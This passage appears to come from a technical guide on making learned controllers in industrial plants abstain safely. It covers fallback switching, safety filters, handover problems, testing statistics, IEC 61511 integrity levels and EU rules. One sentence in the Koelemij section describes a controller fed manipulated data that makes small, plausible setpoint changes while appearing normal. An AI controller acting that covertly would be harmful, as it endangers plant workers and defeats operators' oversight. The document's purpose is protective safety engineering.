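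A successor, FORTRESS, chooses its fallback destinations during operation (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025, *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*). It uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to suggest places where a drone could land. These queries can take several seconds, so FORTRESS makes them during normal flight and stores the results. After an alarm, a faster planner finds a route that avoids hazards such as people or fire. On data from a walking robot, the hazard check had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe scenes) of 90% with one text model but only 66% and 73% with two others. Accuracy varies too much between models to trust the check without testing. Preparing the slow parts of a response in advance still makes sense in a plant, where a batch reactor could always have a shutdown sequence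 ready for its current stage.

### Safety filters

A safety filter abstains partially, because it changes an unsafe action as little as possible and leaves safe ones alone. It uses a barrier function h(x), which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. A simple version chooses the input u that minimises

‖u − u_policy‖², subject to h(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x(t)),

where γ is the share of the remaining margin that one step may use up.

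In the healthy running example, suppose the temperature must stay below 2 degrees, so h = 2 − x, and γ is 0.5. At x = 1, the next temperature may be at most 1.5, which limits the input to 1.2. If the policy proposes −1, the filter passes it unchanged, and if the policy proposes 2, the filter reduces it to 1.2. But if the actuator is twice as strong as in the model, an input of 1.2 raises the temperature to 2.1 degrees, which violates the limit even though the filter allowed the input.

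Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, tested a learned filter on a simulated race car. They trained its barrier to classify a state as safe only if at least one emergency manoeuvre could still avoid a crash, so the safe states were much like a recoverable set. At speeds above 4 metres per second, 4.4% of the states outside an obstacle were ones where no emergency manoeuvre could avoid a crash.

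On 200 new obstacle layouts, the car crashed or left the track on 12 with the planner alone and on none with the filter. It stalled on 31 layouts with the filter and 20 without it, so the filter mostly replaced crashes with stalls. In a plant, that could mean safer operation with some lost production.

Vamsi and colleagues then lowered the friction from 1.0 to 0.70 without updating the models. The planner alone was unsafe on 7 of 16 layouts, and the filtered system was unsafe on 1. This is encouraging but weak evidence (p = 0.07). If they used the same paired test as in the main experiment, that p-value also implies that the planner alone was safe on the one layout where the filtered system was unsafe.

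A filter with the wrong model can be worse than no filter. A conventional filter designed for a simpler car, without tyre saturation or actuator lag, was unsafe on 70 of the 200 layouts, compared with 12 for the unfiltered planner. The learned filter also failed at 6 metres per second, when the front tyres saturated and it steered into the wall. An alarm for changed dynamics is therefore also a reason to doubt any filter that relies on the old dynamics.

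A system can also abstain partially by blending the two controllers' commands, giving the fallback more weight as danger grows. Jäger and colleagues warn that conflicting commands can cancel out. If one controller would steer left around an obstacle and the other right, the blended command may lead straight into it.

### Choosing among several controllers

If the plant has changed permanently, engineers may want a new controller rather than a temporary fallback. Supervisory switching selects one from a list of candidates, each designed for a different model of the plant. The classical method runs all the models in parallel and picks the controller whose model best predicts the measurements.

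In *Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control*, Sun and Jadbabaie (2026) instead try one controller at a time for a fixed period and give it a point if it passes two tests. When choosing the next controller, they favour those with high average scores and add a bonus for those with few trials.

In the first test, the supervisor estimates the state at the start of the period from the first few measurements, then uses the active controller's model to predict the last measurement. A large error suggests that the controller is destabilising the plant. The test detects a destabilising controller at least 40% of the time, so the supervisor may need to run it several times. However, it can't distinguish the correct controller from a wrong one that happens to stabilise the plant. In the running example, u = −x stabilises both the healthy plant and the changed one, so a stability test can't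 show which one is present.

The second test adds a random signal to the input and compares the plant's response with the model's. A wrong but stabilising controller fails this test at least half the time, so it has at most a 3% chance of passing five times in a row. The number of steps the method needs to find the right one among N candidates is proportional to N·log²N, compared with N² for an earlier method by the same authors.

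The guarantee holds only if one of the models is correct, and wear in a real plant may leave none of them correct. The trials can also be dangerous. If a candidate left the changed plant effectively uncontrolled for 20 steps, a deviation of 0.11 degrees would grow to about 4.2 degrees, beyond the recoverable set calculated above. Sun and Jadbabaie's worst-case bound on such growth is exponential in roughly N·log N, although they expect the worst case to be very rare. In their one simulation, with 21 candidates, the method disturbed the system less than classical switching, mainly because it stopped bad trials early. In a plant, engineers should rule out dangerous candidates beforehand and let a Simplex switch interrupt any trial.

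### How handovers go wrong

If the score hovers around the threshold, the two controllers may keep replacing each other, which wears out valves and can destabilise a plant that either controller would keep stable alone. One remedy is a dwell time, which is a minimum period between switches. Another is hysteresis, which means using a stricter threshold for returning control to the learned controller than for taking it away. A dwell time should never delay a switch to the fallback in an emergency. Safety filters have a similar problem near the edge of the safe region, where small fluctuations can repeatedly turn the constraint on and off.

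A handover can also make the actuator jump. Suppose a steady heat load would warm the running example by 1 degree per step, and the policy holds the setpoint with u = −2. A PID fallback whose accumulated error starts at zero initially applies no cooling, so the temperature rises by a degree in five minutes. Bumpless transfer prevents this by setting the accumulated error so that the fallback's first command matches the policy's last one. But if the policy's last command was wrong, copying it prolongs the problem, and it is better to move quickly to the fallback's own command, within the actuator's rate limit.

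Operators get less practice as the learned controller improves, and the handovers that remain tend to be the difficult ones. Regular drills and scheduled periods of running the plant on its fallback help. BCOOLER's live trials alternated daily between the learned and rule-based controllers, which also kept the rule-based controller in regular use.

Scheduled runs also test whether the fallback still suits the plant. The gentle fallback in the previous section, for example, no longer did after the change. After major maintenance, or when a detector indicates that the dynamics have changed, engineers should recalculate the recoverable set as well as check the learned model.

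Finally, one fault may disable both the learned controller and the fallback. For example, if both use the same thermometer and it drifts, both will act on wrong temperatures. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicating a component gives little protection against such shared faults, and recommends different algorithms or sensors. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) applies this idea to automated vehicles, with a separate perception system that uses no AI and takes over when a monitor detects an unfamiliar scene. In a plant, the fallback should ideally have its own sensor, power supply and computer, and should not depend on the learned controller's network connection.

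### Returning control

Getting back to a normal temperature is not enough reason to restore the learned controller, because the fallback may have produced that temperature while the original fault remains. Jäger and colleagues return control when the robot is close enough to its path, without checking why the main controller failed. Sinha and colleagues avoid the question by never returning to normal operation after a failure. Most plants need something in between:

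1. Wait until the state is well inside the recoverable set, with enough margin to survive another handover.
2. Require normal detector scores for a fixed period. If the trigger was an outdoor temperature above 35 °C, for example, wait for an hour below 33 °C.
3. Keep the transition model running while the fallback is in charge. A different controller supplies different inputs, which can expose hidden changes. In the changed plant, the gentle fallback produces an average residual of 0.24 degrees for each degree of deviation, whereas the usual policy produces none.
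4. Return control automatically only when the cause was temporary and known, such as unusual weather. After an unexplained alarm or a suspected equipment fault, require approval from someone who has checked the plant.
5. Start with small permitted moves and a smooth transfer, and widen the limits once the plant has responded as predicted.
6. Limit the number of automatic returns. After a second handover for the same reason within a day, for instance, leave the fallback in charge until an engineer has found the cause.

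## Testing and approving a controller that can abstain

Before a learned controller runs a plant, somebody has to approve the whole system, including its detectors, its rule for abstaining and its fallback. The approver usually didn't build the system and can't check a neural network line by line, so they have to rely on evidence from the builders. The builders should finish each stage of testing before starting the next, because later stages put more of the plant at risk.

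### Intended conditions and plausible shifts

A reviewer should first ask for a written range of conditions in which the controller may act, such as outdoor temperatures of 5–35 °C, cooling loads of 20–90% of capacity, and one or two chillers running. The builders should show how much data they have for each combination of conditions, because separate totals can hide gaps. A plant may have 500 hours of records above 30 °C and 500 hours with a single chiller, but none with both. The number of separate days matters too, since 100 hours from one heatwave are weak evidence about the next one. The records should also contain varied actions, which BCOOLER's first training data lacked. Where data are missing, a fixed limit on temperature or load can keep the controller from acting, with no need for a detector.

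The builders should then list the plausible shifts, using maintenance records, the plant's hazard analysis and the operators' experience. For each shift, they should record the smallest severity that matters, the time available to respond, and the detector or test that should find it. A dormant change, such as a seized standby pump, needs a scheduled test. If a shift has neither a detector nor a test, the approver can at least decide knowingly whether to accept the risk.

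### Injected faults

The builders should choose the severity of each test fault before they run any detector, because severity can determine the result, as it did in the lander benchmark. A reasonable choice is the smallest fault that could push the plant past a limit before an operator would notice.

Tests also need a deadline for each fault. In the running example's changed plant, the fallback had 35 minutes to take over after the policy stopped responding. A detector that raises the alarm after an hour has missed that fault, even if its AUROC is excellent. A trial should count as a success only if the alarm comes in time, the fallback takes over, and the plant stays within its limits.

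Engineers can imitate some faults on the real plant without damaging anything. Halving each command to the valve exactly reproduces the weakened actuator of the running example, and adding an offset to a reading imitates a drifting sensor. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend starting on dedicated test equipment, moving to realistic non-production systems that include real hardware, and only then testing in production. Someone other than the builders should choose a few of the faults and keep them secret until the test, because a detector tuned to a known list will look better on that list than it is.

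### What 60 clean trials show

Suppose a detector catches the fault in all 60 trials. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%,

so the trials show, with 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 5%. One miss would have raised the limit to 7.7%. For n trials without a miss, 3/n is a good approximation.

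The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the faults that will occur in operation. Sixty trials might consist of 12 faults with five random seeds each. If the detector always catches some faults and always misses others, there are effectively only 12 independent trials, and the limit rises to 22%. Basora and colleagues found that detection differed between faults in valve-actuator tests. For any single fault, five trials without a miss show only that the miss rate is below 45%.

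### Running in parallel, then with limited authority

During parallel running, the learned controller receives live measurements and calculates actions, but the old controller still operates the plant. This reveals false alarms, late outputs, problems with missing data, and proposed actions that would break a limit. Thirty days without a false alarm show that the rate is below about one every ten days. Showing that it is below one a month takes about three months without a false alarm. Results from spring are also weak evidence of how the controller will perform in summer.

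Parallel running can't show how the plant would respond to the learned controller's actions. Like an offline test, it can also give the wrong abstention rate, because a different controller is running the plant. Suppose the system in the running example abstains whenever the temperature is more than 0.3 degrees from the setpoint. That happens on about 7% of steps under the gentle controller, u = −0.2·x, but on only 0.6% under the learned policy. A parallel test with the gentle controller running the plant would greatly overstate how often the system would abstain under the learned policy.

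The next stage gives the learned controller limited authority. It might adjust one setpoint within a narrow band, on mild days, with an operator present. The builders should write down in advance which results would justify widening the band and which would justify narrowing it. Before each widening, they should deliberately trigger a handover to the fallback, because a fallback that works at half load may fail near full load.

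CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to limit how much AI actively controls a plant without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice. An operator can review a chiller setpoint every five minutes but not a valve command every second, so faster loops need automatic limits.

These stages provide little evidence about rare, dangerous failures. If no such failure occurs in T hours, the rate is probably below 3/T per hour. Each of BCOOLER's live tests lasted three months, and a test of that length without a dangerous failure would show only that such failures probably happen less than about once a month.

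### Periodic re-tests

An approval should have an expiry date and a list of events that end it sooner, such as retraining, sensor recalibration, major maintenance or a new product. In *When AI Safety Meets Process Safety*, Koelemij (2026), a consultant with over 45 years in process automation, points out that validating an AI system once doesn't guarantee it stays valid.

If three successive versions of a controller each pass 20 trials, only the latest version's 20 count as evidence for it, unless the engineers can show that the versions behave alike. A controller that retrains every day can't go through full acceptance testing each time, so a practical compromise is to require each new version to pass an automated set of fault trials and physical checks, like those the BCOOLER team used, and to repeat the full tests on a schedule. Each full re-test should include some new faults, because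 the builders may have tuned the detector to the old ones.

### Why the protection system stays separate

A safety function is an action that prevents an accident, such as closing a fuel valve when the pressure gets too high. IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for instrumented safety systems (second edition 2016, amended 2017), uses four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For functions that rarely have to act, each level sets a range for the average probability that the function fails when needed. The table gives these ranges and the number of trials without a failure that would show, with 95% confidence, that a function meets the upper limit of each range.

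| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 29,956 |

Sixty clean trials would be enough for SIL 1 based on the number of trials alone. However, the limit applies to the whole function, including the sensor and valve, and the standard also sets design and management requirements that trials can't replace. A simulator could run 3,000 trials overnight, but they would support SIL 3 only for the simulated faults in the simulated plant.

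There is better evidence that conventional protection works. Suppose a pressure switch and its valve develop a hidden dangerous failure once in 100 years on average, and engineers test them every year. A failure then stays hidden for about six months on average, so the protection is out of order about 0.5% of the time, which is within SIL 2. The failure rate comes from records of many similar devices, and each test shows whether this switch and valve still work. The switch also responds to high pressure whatever the cause. A learned detector may catch one cause and miss another, so a successful test with the first is little evidence that it will catch the second.

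The independence of protection layers matters as much as their reliability. If two layers each fail once in 100 demands and their failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 demands. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, such as a fault in a thermometer both layers use, both fail about once in 1,000. A learned detector often uses the controller's own sensors and computer, so it may fail when the controller does. Engineers therefore rarely credit a learned detector as the safety function and instead rely on an independent protection system with its own sensor, logic and valve.

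IEC 61511 also limits what engineers can claim for a control system that isn't built to the standard. They can't claim that it reduces risk by more than a factor of ten, or assume that it fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years). Suppose each dangerous failure would cause an accident unless the protection system acted, and the company will tolerate one such accident in 10,000 years. Even at the lowest failure rate the standard lets engineers assume, the protection system may fail only once in about 880 demands, which requires SIL 2. If the learned controller caused a demand every year, the protection system could fail only once in 10,000 demands, which is the strictest end of SIL 3.

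### Current rules and guidance

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. It is a technical report, so it offers information and guidance instead of requirements that a product can meet. Its successor, TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The comment period for the committee draft of the examples part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed in April 2026.

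In voluntary guidance dated December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control and to provide fail-safes that restore conventional automation or manual operation. They also recommend that the plant's existing safety procedures cover AI failures and ways to bypass the AI. Operators should know how many false alarms to expect for each real fault.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It forbids changes to a control system's settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes while learning. Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them "at all times". Manufacturers must make it possible to record the safety decisions of software-based safety systems and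 keep the data for a year. An emergency stop must work in every operating mode and supplement other safeguards rather than replace them.

The *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) of the EU's machinery experts confirm that safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour need approval from an independent assessor called a notified body. But the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", as the certification company Intertek (2025) points out, so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that stops learning before installation. The official guide to the regulation was still in preparation in April 2026, so a manufacturer with such a network should ask a notified body early.

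The EU AI Act is already partly in force, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed its requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The requirements include human oversight, with the ability to override the system or stop it safely, and the Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. Systems already in use by the relevant date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly.

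Most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements now won't apply directly to machinery, but the European Commission must add equivalent ones to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until there are machinery standards for AI, manufacturers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show compliance. This is little help so far, because the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk AI, which covers quality management.

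The 2026 amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety function. According to the European Union, AI meant only for performance optimisation or automation doesn't perform a safety function. This seems to exclude a controller that only saves energy, but a component still counts as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property. The approver therefore has to consider both the controller's purpose and what happens when it fails. An independent protection system would help show that a failure is not dangerous.

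### Do AI safeguards count as process safety?

Koelemij argues that AI safety researchers try to make the system trustworthy, whereas process safety engineers assume that every operator, sensor and controller will eventually be wrong. Koelemij would let AI optimise, advise and coordinate, but not change trip settings or shutdown logic, and would keep the protection system deterministic and separate from the AI. This is partly because of attacks. A controller fed manipulated data may appear to work normally while it makes small, plausible setpoint changes that together bring the plant closer to an accident.

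Both TR 5469 and the Machinery Regulation allow AI inside safety functions. The best argument for this is that simple protection acts late or can't recognise some hazards at all. A pressure switch responds only once the pressure is high, and no single reading shows that a person has walked into a robot's path. Selvam, Raja and colleagues, in *Process safety in the era of AI*, credit AI with finding early signs of leaks and reducing alarm overload. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), in *Enhancing Process Safety in Industry 4.0* (2024), acknowledges interest in using AI to improve safety but warns against relying on it alone, because AI systems are opaque and sensitive to disturbances.

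The two sides partly disagree about what "count" means. If good abstention cuts the demands on a protection system from one a year to one every ten years, accidents from that cause become ten times rarer, whether or not this is called process safety. But the approver shouldn't accept weaker protection in return, because a shift that nobody anticipated could bring the demands back. Koelemij's rule is the better default wherever a simple measurement can trigger the protection. Where no simple measurement can, as with the person near the robot, a learned safety function may be better than nothing if a conventional limit on the robot's speed or force reduces the harm when the function fails.
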